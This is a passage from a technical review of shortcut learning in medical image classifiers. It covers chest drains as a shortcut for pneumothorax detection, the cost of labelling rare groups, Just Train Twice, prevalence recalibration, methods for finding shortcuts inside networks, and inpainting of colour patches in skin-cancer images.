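They also labelled 1,011 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection that already had labels for four kinds of tube. They measured agreement between the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for chest drains and 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, but only moderate for feeding tubes and breathing tubes. The existing labels came from written reports, and a neural network had extracted about 90% of them, so some of the disagreements may be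 the network's mistakes.

Cheplygina and colleagues also checked the non-expert labels indirectly against a radiologist's. They trained a drain detector on the non-expert labels, and its AUROC was 0.92 on other images labelled by the non-experts and 0.90 on held-out images labelled by the radiologist. If the non-experts had often mistaken other tubes for drains, the detector should have done noticeably worse on the radiologist's images. Nobody compared the two sets of labels image by image, because the non-expert set left out the images that the radiologist had labelled.

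The radiologist found drains in 80% of the pneumothoraces in the NIH test set, whereas the non-experts found them in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women in their part of the collection. This discrepancy remains unexplained, and Olesen and colleagues give it as a reason for caution. If the true share were 80% in both parts, the non-experts would have missed around four in ten drains. But the radiologist and the non-experts labelled different patients, so the true shares may differ.

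Cheplygina and colleagues suggest that tubes are easier to label than diagnoses. When they compared several sets of labels for the NIH images, including sets by experts who had reviewed the images, they found little or no agreement on pneumonia. They also warn that their annotators had worked hard to learn the subject, and that crowd workers paid by the image might do worse. They advise against ever using non-expert labels to claim that one method is better than another.

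It would therefore be sensible for trained non-experts to label the training images and for a radiologist to check the test images. The radiologist should also spend some time on the validation set, because Idrissi and colleagues found that much depends on it.

### Labels from reports and other networks

Radiologists often mention drains in their reports, so a program can search for them. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) searched the reports of the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, using a language-processing program and a list of terms that radiologists helped to compile, including "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube". The study trained a drain detector on the resulting labels and used it to label the NIH images. With these labels, the study closely reproduced the gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found.

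This is encouraging, but an average gap can still appear despite many individual errors. Random detector errors blur the difference between the groups, so the measured gap is likely to be too small. Systematic errors are worse. For instance, a detector that misses thin drains puts those images in the "no drain" group, where they can make a model seem better at finding untreated cases than it is.

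The disease label can be wrong as well. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* notes that some images labeled positive in the NIH collection were taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible trace of the pneumothorax, and a network can learn no other sign of it from that image. The study therefore repeated its main test on the SIIM-ACR collection, where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

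### What it costs to find the rare cases

Once the disease labels exist, a developer can search for each rare group separately. In the invented collection of 10,000 X-rays, 200 of the 1,000 pneumothoraces have no drain, or one in five, so finding 100 of them takes about 500 readings of positive images. Only 180 of the 9,000 negative images show a drain, or one in fifty, so finding 100 of those takes about 5,000 readings. Negative images with a drain matter less to patients but take ten times as much work to find. Without them, the developer can't tell whether a drain alone sets off the alert.

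Neither Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues nor Cheplygina and colleagues report how long the labelling took. If one reading takes ten seconds, the 5,500 readings take about 15 hours. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a clinician costs $100 an hour, which would put the total at roughly $1,500. A student would be cheaper. At a minute per reading, the labelling would take about 92 hours, which is a lot for one radiologist but not for a company that wants to sell the model.

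The result depends heavily on how common drains are. In the CheXpert sample of Olesen and colleagues, between 15% and 23% of the patients without a pneumothorax had a drain. At those rates, finding 100 such patients takes only about 430 to 680 readings.

A drain detector can also shorten the search. If it flags 90% of the images with drains and 10% of those without, it flags 162 images with drains and 882 without among the 9,000 negatives. A person who reads only the flagged images then finds 100 drains in about 640 readings instead of 5,000. However, the resulting sample is biased because it excludes drains that the detector misses.

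Each additional shortcut doubles the number of groups. If there are k shortcuts, each either present or absent, they can combine in 2^k ways. Each combination can occur with or without the disease, which gives 2 × 2^k = 2^(k+1) groups. One shortcut makes 4 groups, two make 8 and seven make 256.

Suppose that cables from a heart monitor appear in 10% of the images in each of the four original groups. The smallest of the eight new groups, patients with a drain and cables but no pneumothorax, has 18 images. Balanced sampling would then keep 8 × 18 = 144 of the 10,000 X-rays, compared with 720 for drains alone. Finding 100 such patients would require reading 50,000 negative images, more than the collection contains. An annotator already looking at an X-ray can record cables as well as drains with little extra effort, but that doesn't make up for the shortage of images.

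A dataset can realistically have seven shortcuts. Saab and colleagues used a collection of skin images with dark corners, hair, rulers, ink and three other known shortcuts. If its 1,822 training images were divided by class and by the presence or absence of each shortcut, the groups would average about seven images each.

### Shortcuts that are hard to label

A radiologist can see whether a drain is present or absent. Contrast and sharpness, however, vary by degree with the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the image, so there is no obvious point at which to call an image "sharp".

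Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, avoid labelling by hand. They split 46,894 normal X-rays randomly in half, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the networks could learn only the alteration. Each network then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from one hospital group, which had collected positive and negative cases at the same sites over the same period. On the original images, each network had to perform near chance at separating positive from negative cases, and its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered one class, it separated the two perfectly.

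They applied the networks to other collections. On COVIDx, a popular public set of COVID-19 X-rays, the sharpness network separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81. On three collections that medical professionals had compiled, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test images but 0.57 to 0.61 on these three collections. A classifier trained on the hospital group's images scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

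With this method, a developer can find out that a collection has a problem before building a model, without any annotation work. The method does not remove the problem, and it detects only a property that someone has thought to train a network to find.

Unknown shortcuts are harder still, but there are ways to tell that they exist. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out a rectangle containing the lungs in PadChest images and trained networks on what was left. The AUROC was still at least 0.74 for each of five diseases. Networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. Some of this performance may be legitimate, because an enlarged heart and some fluid are visible outside the outline of the lungs. But the results held for all five diseases, including pneumonia, and the researchers conclude that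 the networks probably use shortcuts, though the test cannot identify which ones.

Clustering can narrow the search for shortcuts. Olesen and colleagues grouped X-rays by how a network represented them, then compared the clusters where its predictions were best and worst. They were studying atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed that the clusters seemed to differ in how often heart-monitor cables appeared. To check this, they labelled 100 images from each of four clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst cluster and 10% of the sample from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. These 400 labels, again made by non-experts, were enough to reveal a previously unannotated shortcut.

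*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that clustering may miss some causes of failure, because training encourages networks to ignore nuisance properties of an image, which then leave little trace in the representation. This concern seems weaker for shortcuts than for other causes of failure, since a network that bases its answer on contrast has to represent contrast somehow. A person looking at the resulting clusters might still not recognise contrast as the difference between them.

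Patient attributes pose a different difficulty because nobody can reliably label them by looking at an X-ray, so developers depend on records. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, wanted to divide their images evenly by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner manufacturer and exposure, and had to exclude patients for whom these data were missing. Technical records were also incomplete. The field for the direction of the X-ray described it for only 56.5% of the images, and 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as frontal.

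In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems. They may process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, if other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) would not be enough, and if they meet conditions on security, access and deletion. Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so a developer in Europe will usually find it easier to group patients by sex than by ethnicity, regardless of which one the model uses.

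### Marking the disease instead of the shortcut

A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can have radiologists mark where the disease is. Saab and colleagues tested this on the SIIM-ACR dataset, which contains 12,047 X-rays, 2,669 of them with a pneumothorax. They trained some networks on yes-or-no labels and others to predict which pixels belong to the pneumothorax, using either rough boxes or exact outlines. Most of the drain lies outside the outline, so a network that responds to the drain marks the wrong pixels, which increases its loss.

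The comparison included two methods that infer the groups without annotations. Just Train Twice (JTT) infers them from a first model's errors, and GEORGE does so by clustering a first model's representation. The table gives the AUROC for all test images and for misaligned cases only.

| Training labels | All cases | Misaligned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, ERM | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Yes or no, JTT | 0.93 | 0.56 |
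| Yes or no, GEORGE | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Boxes | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Outlines | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Outlines gave by far the best result on misaligned cases without reducing overall performance. Some gap remained, perhaps because the tip of a drain often lies inside the pneumothorax, or because treated pneumothoraces are larger and easier to see.

Tracing a collapsed lung is a diagnostic task, so it does need an expert. Saab and colleagues estimate the extra cost from the number of clicks, at one second per click. A yes-or-no label takes one click, a box two and an outline about 45. For 10,000 positive images, boxes would add $280 and outlines $12,200. The estimate leaves out the time spent finding the abnormality, which all three labels require. For the 1,000 pneumothoraces in the invented collection, outlines would add about $1,200, similar to the cost of searching for drains at ten seconds per image.

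Outlines also help when there are fewer of them. With 600 training images, half of them positive, the AUROC on misaligned cases was 0.66. A training method that also learns from images without outlines raised it to 0.68, and another that makes the representations of diseased pixels more similar raised it to 0.70.

How well location labels work depends on where the shortcut is in the image. On the skin images, outlines raised the AUROC from 0.36 to 0.73, but boxes lowered it to 0.31. The boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines, so they included more of the rulers, bubbles and hair. Even outlines can't exclude hair, which usually lies across the lesion. Contrast and sharpness affect every pixel, so location labels offer little protection against shortcuts based on them.

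*The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that methods that force a classifier to focus only on abnormal regions did no better than ERM in medical image classification. Saab and colleagues, who had more success, changed the task to finding the disease instead of restricting what the classifier could use. That may explain the difference in results, but no study here compares the two approaches directly.

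### Recalibrating each group

Group annotations can also be used to correct a model's scores after training. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, start from the observation that ERM tends to produce *calibrated* scores, meaning that among patients with a score of 0.8, about 80% have the disease. This also holds within each group. In the invented collection, 81.6% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 2.2% of those without, so in a calibrated model the drain alone makes a patient's score much higher.

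Kina and Petersen correct this by adjusting both groups to the same prevalence. If r is the original score, π_g the prevalence in the patient's group and π* the common prevalence, the new score is:

(π*/π_g) × r / [(π*/π_g) × r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) × (1 − r)]

Suppose π* is 0.5 and a patient without a drain has a score of 0.10. The first term is (0.5/0.022) × 0.10, or about 2.27, and the second is (0.5/0.978) × 0.90, or about 0.46. The new score is 2.27/(2.27 + 0.46) = 0.83. For a patient with a drain and a score of 0.60, the same calculation gives 0.25. The second patient now ranks below the first, because 0.60 is low for somebody with a drain and 0.10 is high for somebody without one.

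The formula never changes the order of two patients who have the same drain status. It has the same effect as setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without drains. It therefore can't fix the invented model that responds only to drains, and neither could a single new threshold. The formula works only if the network has learned something about the collapsed lung and the drain's effect on the score is masking it.

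To test this, Kina and Petersen needed far more drain labels than Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had collected for CheXpert, so they trained a drain classifier on the existing labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, but with so few images the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.74 and 0.94. They ran the classifier on all the frontal X-rays in CheXpert and kept only its most confident predictions, with cut-offs at the 10th and 90th percentiles of its validation scores. From these images they built a training set of 2,307 X-rays, in which 75% of the images with a pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of the other images did not. The test set had 100 images, divided equally among the four groups.

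In practice, they fitted a flexible calibration curve for each group on the validation set, weighting the images so that both groups had the same prevalence. The table shows the AUROC on aligned and misaligned cases, averaged over ten runs. They trained the DenseNet network in full but froze the encoders of MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, two large medical models. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer on a small group-balanced set.

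| Network | Method | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | ERM | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet | ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet | DFR | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet | DFR, recalibrated | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| MedSigLIP | ERM | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedSigLIP | ERM, recalibrated | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | ERM | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight | ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.89 |

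An AUROC of 0.23 on misaligned cases means that the DenseNet scored a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with an untreated pneumothorax in 77% of pairs. Recalibration reduced this to 27% without changing any of the network's weights, so the network already contained the diagnostic information. Kina and Petersen rank methods by the harmonic mean of the two columns, which is low if either value is low. On the DenseNet, recalibrated ERM had the highest mean of all the methods they tested, including JTT. It also came first on SIIM-ACR, ahead of the box method of Saab and colleagues.

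Much of the original AUROC of 0.995 on aligned cases came from recognising drains, so the fall to 0.73 is a smaller loss than it seems. Both frozen models ended up better on misaligned than on aligned cases, which is more worrying because it may mean that the correction overshot. The test sets are also very small, with 25 images in each group, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. That is too small to explain the rise from 0.23, but it makes the comparison with DFR much less certain.

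Recalibration needs only the model's scores and a set of annotated images. If the vendor's software shows the scores, a hospital without access to the weights could in principle recalibrate the model or set the two thresholds itself. However, someone has to supply the drain status of every new patient, whereas group DRO and balanced sampling need this information only during development.

A wrong entry can do harm. If the patient with an untreated pneumothorax and a score of 0.10 is entered as having a drain, the new score is 0.02 instead of 0.83. If the patient with a drain and a score of 0.60 is entered as having none, the new score is 0.99 instead of 0.25. The staff who request the X-ray usually know whether the patient has a drain, but they would have to record it every time.

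A drain detector could do this automatically. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built one into a system for finding missed pneumothoraces and reported comparable performance on X-rays with and without tubes. Kina and Petersen's experiment doesn't show how well recalibration would work with such a detector, because they discarded the images on which their own detector was unsure, and a hospital can't exclude patients with such images.

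Their alternative adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference in average score between patients with and without drains, calculated separately for those with and without a pneumothorax. The finished model needs no drain status. With MedImageInsight's frozen encoder, this reached 0.77 on aligned and 0.89 on misaligned cases, slightly better than recalibration. With MedSigLIP it reached 0.68 and 0.86, somewhat worse. But the penalty requires training a new classifier on top of the encoder, which a hospital that has only the scores can't do.

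## Just Train Twice: guessing the groups from a model's errors

A network that relies on chest drains gets the misaligned images wrong. Its errors on the training set are therefore a rough list of the images that an annotator would otherwise have to search for. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method on this observation. Just Train Twice (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
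2. Collect all the training images that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Put several copies of each image in the error set into a new training set, along with one copy of every other image.
4. Train a second network with ERM on the new set.

Nobody has to record which training images show a drain, but the first network has to stop training at the right time. If it stops before it has learned the shortcut, its errors are a poor guide to the groups. With too much training, it memorises the exceptions and the error set is almost empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

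### How many copies

In the invented collection of 10,000 X-rays, a first network that responds only to drains misclassifies exactly the 380 misaligned images, which are the 200 of untreated pneumothoraces and the 180 of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. JTT has found both rare groups without any group annotations. What the second network learns depends on how many copies of these images it trains on.

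| Copies of each misclassified image | Share with pneumothorax, drain | Share with pneumothorax, no drain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain ERM) | 82% | 2% |
| 5 | 47% | 10% |
| 14 | 24% | 24% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |

With five copies, a pneumothorax is still much more likely when a drain is present. With 14, it is equally likely with or without a drain, so the network has to use other features. With 50, the correlation reverses, and the network can use the absence of a drain as a new shortcut. The ideal number is the square root of (800 × 8,820)/(200 × 180), which is 14, but a developer can't calculate it without knowing the sizes of the four groups.

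Wrong disease labels make the problem worse. Suppose that 300 of the 9,620 aligned images are mislabeled. The network classifies these patients correctly but disagrees with their labels, so their images enter the error set too. The set now contains 680 images, 44% of them mislabeled. When JTT includes 14 copies of each, mislabeled images increase from 3% of the training set to 22%.

If the mistakes are spread evenly, about 275 of the 300 are X-rays with neither drain nor disease that were mislabelled as pneumothorax. They have the same label as untreated pneumothoraces, the group JTT is meant to help, and like them show no drain. The second network would therefore train on 275 X-rays of normal lungs and 200 of collapsed lungs, all with the same label and weight.

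A 3% error rate is plausible for labels that a program has extracted from radiologists' reports. A radiologist who checked "no finding" labels for Zhang and colleagues found that more than a third of them were wrong. The rate for pneumothorax may be quite different, but a developer who plans to use JTT should first have an expert check a sample of the error set, because it takes expertise to judge whether a lung has collapsed.

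### Results on the standard benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on the four collections that Idrissi and colleagues also used. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| Collection | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 88.0 |
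| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 78.6 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 |

JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on average, although Group DRO had group annotations for every training example. The image results are now mainly of historical interest. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision transformers, a newer type of network, reach roughly 90% accuracy or more in the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA with ordinary training.

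The error sets were much less pure than the one in the invented collection. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of the set. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified these because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

When the researchers removed these aligned images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of JTT's benefit therefore came from showing the network more of the rare class, which a developer can do using only the ordinary labels. On CivilComments, balancing the labels alone did about as well as Group DRO.

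On chest drains, JTT helped only a little in the comparison by Saab and colleagues.

### Choosing the settings without group annotations

JTT needs no group annotations for training, but Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of copies by worst-group accuracy on an annotated validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Plain ERM with well-chosen settings had higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

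The validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation images, or 119. But the Waterbirds validation set is balanced. A random sample of 119 images from the invented collection would contain only two or three untreated pneumothoraces, too few to compare settings, so the developer would have to search for more, at the costs worked out for drains.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how methods perform with no group annotations at all. They trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets, including three of chest X-rays. Methods that normally need groups used the classes instead, so Group DRO minimised the loss of whichever class, diseased or healthy, did worse. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

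| Method | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.6 | 41.7 | 50.1 |
| JTT | 64.9 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Group DRO on classes | 67.4 | 74.7 | 59.2 |
| Balanced sampling of classes | 67.5 | 74.3 | 55.0 |

The large improvements on CheXpert have little to do with shortcuts. Yang and colleagues classify its main problems as rare patient attributes and unequal classes, and ERM gives little weight to the smaller class. Of the three X-ray datasets, they identify a spurious correlation only in CXRMultisite. JTT gained almost eight points on that dataset, but Group DRO on classes gained nine. Over all 12 datasets, JTT averaged 60.1%, barely more than ERM's 59.9%, while Group DRO on classes averaged 64.5%. A developer without group annotations would therefore do better to start by balancing the classes.

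The benchmark's more encouraging result is that *worst-class accuracy*, the lower of a model's sensitivity and specificity, works well for choosing a model and requires only disease labels. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared criteria for deciding when to stop training. Using worst-class accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 8.4 for AUROC and 15.0 for overall accuracy. On CheXpert the gaps were 0.4, 10.4 and 30.9 points.

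The criterion also works in the invented collection, where the wrong model had the higher overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is 80% for the model that responds only to drains and 95% for the one that recognises the collapsed lung.

But this depends on how many pneumothoraces have no drain. If 960 of the 1,000 had one, the drain model's sensitivity would be 96%, and it would again score higher. In Müller and Berens's effusion benchmark, where 95% of the training images were aligned, a model that looked only at the patient's sex would have a worst-class accuracy of 95% on images with the same mix. Hardly any real effusion detector could match that. So worst-class accuracy is least reliable when the shortcut is strongest.

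Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision* (the share of positive predictions that are correct), which means more false alarms in a hospital.

### Why images and labels are not enough

A better criterion can't solve this problem in general. Lin, Tan and colleagues proved in *ZIN* (2022) that pooled images and labels do not determine which features are core and which are shortcuts. They define a core feature as a direct cause of the label, whose relationship to the label stays the same across data sources.

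Their proof includes an example with two yes-or-no features, which could be haze at the base of the lung and a thin line near the top. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 5,000 X-rays, and half of the 10,000 are positive. A feature matches the label if it is present in a positive image or absent from a negative one.

| Features that match the label | Images |
|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 |
| Only the line | 2,125 |
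| Only the haze | 1,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

Two different situations would produce exactly these numbers:

- The haze is the core feature and matches the label in 75% of the images at both hospitals. The line is a shortcut that matches in 80% at the first hospital and 90% at the second.
- The line is the core feature and matches the label in 85% of the images at both hospitals. The haze is a shortcut that matches in 80% at the first hospital and 70% at the second.

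An algorithm that receives only the pooled images and labels gets the same data in both situations, so any feature it picks will be wrong in one of them. Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help. If the algorithm also knows which hospital each image came from, it can check which feature is equally reliable at both. Lin and colleagues proved that for any such mixture of sources, another explanation with different core features fits the same data.

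They also demonstrated it with images of coloured digits. In one version, the digit's shape was the core feature and its colour the shortcut, and the other version reversed these roles. The table shows test accuracy in percent. Like JTT, EIIL and Learning from Failure use a first model's mistakes to guide a second. Invariant risk minimisation was given the source of each image.

| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
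|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only the method with the extra information did well on both versions. EIIL appeared to solve shortcut learning on the first version but removed the core feature on the second.

Methods that work without group annotations therefore rely on assumptions. For JTT and EIIL, the assumption is that the first network learns mainly the shortcut. If large, obvious pneumothoraces were the easiest thing to learn in a collection, the first network would instead misclassify small pneumothoraces and images with wrong labels. Some other methods divide the images into clusters, on the assumption that shortcuts differ more between clusters than core features do.

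The alternative is to supply more information. A radiologist's outlines do this, and so does a group-annotated validation set, which helps explain why JTT does so badly without one. Lin and colleagues propose a method that uses details often already on record, such as when or where an image was taken. It learns to use these details to sort the images into subsets that differ in how reliable the shortcut is, then penalises the network for using features whose relationship to the label changes between subsets. For X-rays, the scanner model or the date might work, but only if the shortcut's reliability varies with it.

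Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that methods which infer the groups still need group annotations for validation, to specify which shortcut to remove. Their method compares images that a network correctly assigns to a class, such as pneumothorax, with images it wrongly assigns to that class. It searches the network's representation for features that lead to that prediction in both sets, then retrains the final layer not to use them.

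Just Train Twice assumes that any feature a false alarm shares with a true case is not evidence of the disease. This is correct if the false alarm is a patient with a chest drain and no pneumothorax. But a skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and then the shared feature is the line that radiologists look for.

### Finding shortcuts inside the network

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, describes detecting shortcuts as a prerequisite for many remedies, because those remedies work only on shortcuts the developer already knows. One way to detect unknown shortcuts is to examine what a trained network has learned and ask an expert about anything suspicious.

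Reveal2Revise is a procedure of this kind. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended it and tested it on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It has four steps:

1. For each image in a class, a program calculates how much each of the network's internal features contributed to the prediction. It then clusters images with similar patterns, and people inspect the unusual clusters. In the skin photographs, one such cluster consisted of images with plasters.
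2. Using a few images with plasters and a few without, a simple classifier finds a direction in the representation that separates them. The program scores all the other images along this direction, people check those with the highest scores, and the classifier learns from their corrections.
3. The developer either continues training with a penalty for using this direction or removes it from the representation whenever the network makes a prediction, which needs no further training.
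4. The developer adds the artefact to test images of every class and measures the accuracy again.

The second step considerably reduces annotation work because people can start with the images most likely to contain the artefact. It also revealed rulers and pacemakers that the existing annotations had missed.

To test the repairs, Pahde and colleagues added artefacts to the training images of one class. One version of the repair removes the direction only from images that seem to contain the artefact, so that it doesn't affect the other images. The table shows its accuracy on clean test images and on images with the artefact added.

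| Images | Artefact | Clean | With artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive tract | printed time | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays | extra brightness | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Skin | dark circle, as from a microscope | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Every repair that Pahde and colleagues tried improved accuracy on images with the artefact, but the skin network's accuracy still fell by 27 points when the circle was present. They also warn of "collateral damage" when a shortcut and a core feature overlap in the representation. For example, a network may represent the colours of a suspicious mole together with natural variation in skin tone.

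Experts still have to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease, check the images that the program retrieves, and choose what the network should unlearn. This is much less work than annotating a whole collection, but it's the part that requires medical knowledge, so Ahsan and colleagues' objection that experts are expensive still applies on a smaller scale.

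A very common shortcut may also not look unusual. The printed time and an artificial disturbance in the heart recordings were not always outliers, and Pahde and colleagues suggest also examining the network's typical patterns. If 80% of pneumothoraces have a drain, for example, relying on the drain is the typical pattern, and the untreated cases are the outliers.

Kuhn and colleagues automated more of the search. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and can work with any number of them, so a program can delete the squares that show a shortcut. Their method sorts the images into two clusters by the network's representation of them and finds the squares that best distinguish each cluster from the other. Language models then describe these squares so a person can judge whether they show a shortcut.

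A rule can also make this choice automatically by selecting a cluster that comes mostly from one class, where the network is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the other. The method then deletes squares like those in the cluster from every image and retrains the final layer on what is left.

The researchers tested this automatic version on skin photographs, where coloured plasters appeared mostly with benign lesions, and on knee X-rays, where letters marking the left or right side appeared mostly with healthy joints. In the table, "shortcut group" means diseased images that contain the shortcut, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

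| Method | Skin, shortcut group | Skin, average | Knee, shortcut group | Knee, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.7 | 86.2 | 37.3 | 76.5 |
| SUBG | 52.7 | 74.3 | 47.7 | 57.3 |
| DFR | 59.3 | 87.7 | 41.7 | 77.8 |
| JTT | 66.3 | 82.7 | 40.0 | 78.1 |
| Deleting squares | 74.7 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 81.0 |

Deleting squares was best on every measure, and the skin experiment took about two minutes, compared with 48 for JTT. However, the tests suited it well. According to the supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, the researchers cut one "R" and one "L" out of a hand X-ray and pasted them into the corners of the knee images, so the letters varied less than real markers do. The program found the letters in every image that had them and deleted nothing from the others. The skin data also put SUBG at a large disadvantage, because only ten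 malignant training images had a plaster, which left it with 40 images in total.

The automatic rule always selects one of the two clusters, even if neither contains a shortcut, and given the proof by Lin and colleagues, it can't always be right. A human check is therefore important. In a study, 50 participants identified the shortcut from the written descriptions 91% of the time, compared with 51% expected from guessing. But every set of descriptions came from a cluster that contained a shortcut, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice when a cluster contained none.

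Kuhn and colleagues also ran their method on CelebA and found that removing one shortcut led the network to use another, such as shirt collars or neckties. Deleting squares could also remove some evidence of the disease where a chest drain overlaps the pneumothorax.

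## Coloured patches in skin-cancer images: removing the shortcut by inpainting

Just Train Twice can only give more weight to exceptions already in the training set. In a widely used collection of skin images, thousands of benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, but no malignant lesion does. As with the COVID-19 collections, reweighting cannot correct this, so researchers have tried editing the images instead.

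### A group with no images

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used 21,804 skin-lesion images from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) to train a network to recognise skin cancer. The coloured patches in these images are bright ovals for calibrating colour, though some studies describe them as plasters.

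| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Malignant, patch | 0 |
| Malignant, no patch | 2,506 |
| Benign, patch | 8,973 |
| Benign, no patch | 10,325 |

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed them next to benign lesions. The correlation between patches and benign lesions is therefore an accident of how the archive was assembled, and a clinic could also place a patch beside a melanoma.

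In this archive, every lesion with a patch is benign, while about 20% of the lesions without a patch are malignant. Group DRO can't raise the weight of malignant lesions with patches because there are no such images on which to compute a loss. Balanced sampling would leave no images because the smallest group is empty. Just Train Twice would find no errors among the lesions with patches, because classifying them all as benign is always correct. Kina and Petersen's recalibration formula also fails, because it divides by the prevalence of the disease among images with the shortcut, which is zero here.

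A developer can remove the shortcut by editing the training images in one of two ways. Pasting patches into malignant images supplies the missing examples of malignant lesions with patches. Removing patches from benign images leaves no patches in the training set, so the network can't learn to associate them with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues removed patches to correct the problem and pasted them in only to test the result.

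### Replacing the patches with skin

*Inpainting* fills a masked region of an image with generated pixels that match its surroundings. The procedure has five steps:

1. A segmentation program divides each image into regions of similar pixels. A patch usually forms its own region, and a rule identifies it because its average colour differs from that of skin. This produces a mask, which marks the pixels to replace.
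2. The researchers enlarge each mask slightly. Some of the original masks had left a rim of the patch uncovered, and an inpainting network might have used this rim to restore the patch instead of removing it.
3. An inpainting network that has already learned to fill gaps in pictures of celebrities' faces trains for 25 more epochs on skin images without patches. The program hides random ovals near the edges of these images, and the network learns to reconstruct the missing skin.
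4. The inpainting network replaces the patches in the training images.
5. The researchers train the classifier again on the edited images.

Nauta and colleagues used VGG16, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, as the classifier. They froze the layers that extract features and trained only the final classification layers, both before and after the repair.

None of these steps required a dermatologist. The masks came from an earlier study by Rieger, Singh and colleagues, who generated them with the colour rule. That rule compares each region with a typical Caucasian skin tone, so it would probably need adjustment for a collection that included more patients with dark skin.

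### Checking for damage from the editing

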